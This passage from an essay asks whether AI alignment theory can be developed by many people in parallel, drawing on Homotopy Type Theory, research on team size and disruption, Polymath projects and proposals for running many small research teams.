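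The programme owed much to Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who wanted computers to check his proofs. His central idea was the *univalence axiom*, under which, roughly, structures that are equivalent in every relevant respect may be treated as equal. For example, someone who proves a theorem about whole numbers in decimal can then transfer it to whole numbers in binary.

But Voevodsky supplied only part of the framing. Steve Awodey and Michael Warren had independently connected type theory with homotopy theory, and Martin Hofmann and Thomas Streicher had found a forerunner of the idea in the 1990s. One of the book's most important concepts, the *higher inductive type*, came out of discussions among four mathematicians, including Warren, at a meeting in 2011. It can define a circle, for example, by a point and a path from that point back to itself. These discussions show that a small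 group can extend a framing as well as solve problems within it.

The participants had advantages that an open crowd would lack. Many were specialists who spent months in the same building, which is a good way to pass on tacit knowledge. They could also test each new definition by trying to prove things with it and checking the proofs by computer. Their success shows that a theory need not come from one mind, but it is weaker evidence about whether strangers could have built it in blog comments.

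### What research on team size shows

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tried to measure how large and small teams differ. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. For each one, they checked whether later work cited it alone or together with the earlier work it had built on. People who cite a paper without its sources may be treating it as a new starting point.

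The measure is (a − b) / (a + b + c), where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its sources, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its sources. If a is 6, b is 2 and c is 2, the paper scores 0.4. A score of 1 means that the paper has displaced its sources in later citations, and −1 means that every later paper counted cites both.

The average paper's disruption score fell by about 70 percentiles as team size rose from one to 50, compared with about 30 for patents and 50 for software. Differences in topic explained only a small part of the drop, and the same people tended to produce less disruptive work when they moved to a larger team. This fits the idea that new framings come from individuals and small groups, while large teams develop them.

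A paper with a long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of its sources, which lowers its score on this measure however original it is. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued that the growth of reference lists has distorted the results, and found discrepancies when they re-examined the effect of team size. The measure also depends on the names printed on a paper, so a database would presumably count D. H. J. Polymath as a single author.

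Even if the pattern is real, it is weak evidence about whether a framing has to belong to one person. A team of three is small by this standard, but its members still have to explain their ideas to one another. Pease and colleagues describe a study of 192 groups of two to five people, in which the intelligence of the cleverest member did not predict how well the group did. Groups did better when their members were socially sensitive and took turns in conversation. However, these groups worked on short laboratory tasks rather than spending years developing a concept.

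### Running many framings at once

Even if each framing needs one person's time, a field can use more people by trying more framings. The researcher who complained about stacking considered a simple model in which every approach would succeed after exactly 30 years, so adding people would save no time. A reader pointed out that adding people would help if the time were unpredictable. If each approach took 30 years on average but had the same chance of succeeding in any year, the first of ten independent approaches would succeed after an average of three years.

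Another reader thought that every approach would need some minimum time. If that is ten years, followed by an unpredictable period that averages 20, a single researcher still takes 30 years on average. With ten researchers, the first success comes after about 12 years, and adding more people can't bring it below ten. How much the extra researchers help depends on how soon somebody needs the answer. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares expects at best a handful of years between the first rudimentary human-level AI and the deadline for the work. He accepts that alignment needs both work that people can do in parallel and work that they must do in sequence, but thinks the parallel work is not the bottleneck.

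Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, draws the opposite conclusion from similar premises. Kidd argues that if little time is left, the existing teams may run out of it, and that a field without a paradigm needs more plans, ideally ones that would fail for different reasons. In *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, someone suggests forming a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that perhaps 1 per cent will succeed. If their chances are independent, a hundred teams have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Someone else replies that this only repeats the theoretical work many times, in the hope that one team succeeds, rather than dividing it.

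That description is fair. It also distinguishes the plan from Polymath, because the plan's teams would benefit from knowing which approaches had failed but would not be working on one another's unfinished ideas.

### A few people set the framing and many work within it

Some people in the field take the intermediate view that a few people with unusual intuition have to create a paradigm before many others can work out its consequences in parallel. *Homotopy Type Theory* roughly fits this description, although its contributors also added to the framing.

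The hosts of Polymath did some of this framing. Gowers chose the first problem, the notation and the initial approach, but he and Tao both kept judging where the discussion should go next, so the role did not belong to one person. According to Pease and colleagues, Cranshaw and Kittur also identified a possible third leader.

Cranshaw and Kittur also found that the leaders could divide the work only so far. The main proof and Tao's sub-project on short strings could proceed in parallel, but attempts to divide the work within either mostly failed, apart from a reading group on the background material. Division worked where someone could state two separate questions in advance.

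However, these hosts never had to tell everyone that the question had changed. When ARC moved from training an honest reporter to estimating what a network will do, people who had been working on reporters needed to know why, and whether their results still mattered. A host in alignment would have to explain such changes regularly, without a fixed theorem to show that the new direction was better. Thomas Kitching, who led the dark matter competition, told Ball that the key to using a crowd is "working out the correct questions to ask". He expected crowds to be better at answering questions than at posing them.

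A crowd might still help with the questions. Benson-Tilsen proposes preparing all the relevant concepts before trying to settle any of them. For each concept, somebody would collect clear examples, clear non-examples and borderline cases, list the formal definitions that capture part of it, and note where people make conflicting demands on it. A researcher working on corrigibility could then draw on work that others had already done on "flaw" or "deceive". Mateusz Bagiński pointed out that analysing a concept may bias people towards keeping it, so the method now includes asking whether they could do without it.

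Different people could do much of this preparation in short contributions, and a reader can judge a borderline case without sharing anyone's whole view of alignment. The collection would also stay useful if the framing changed, because a new definition would have to deal with many of the same cases. Someone would still have to think of new concepts that might be useful, which Benson-Tilsen considers the hardest part. He presented the method as the first obvious thing to try, and had not tested it.
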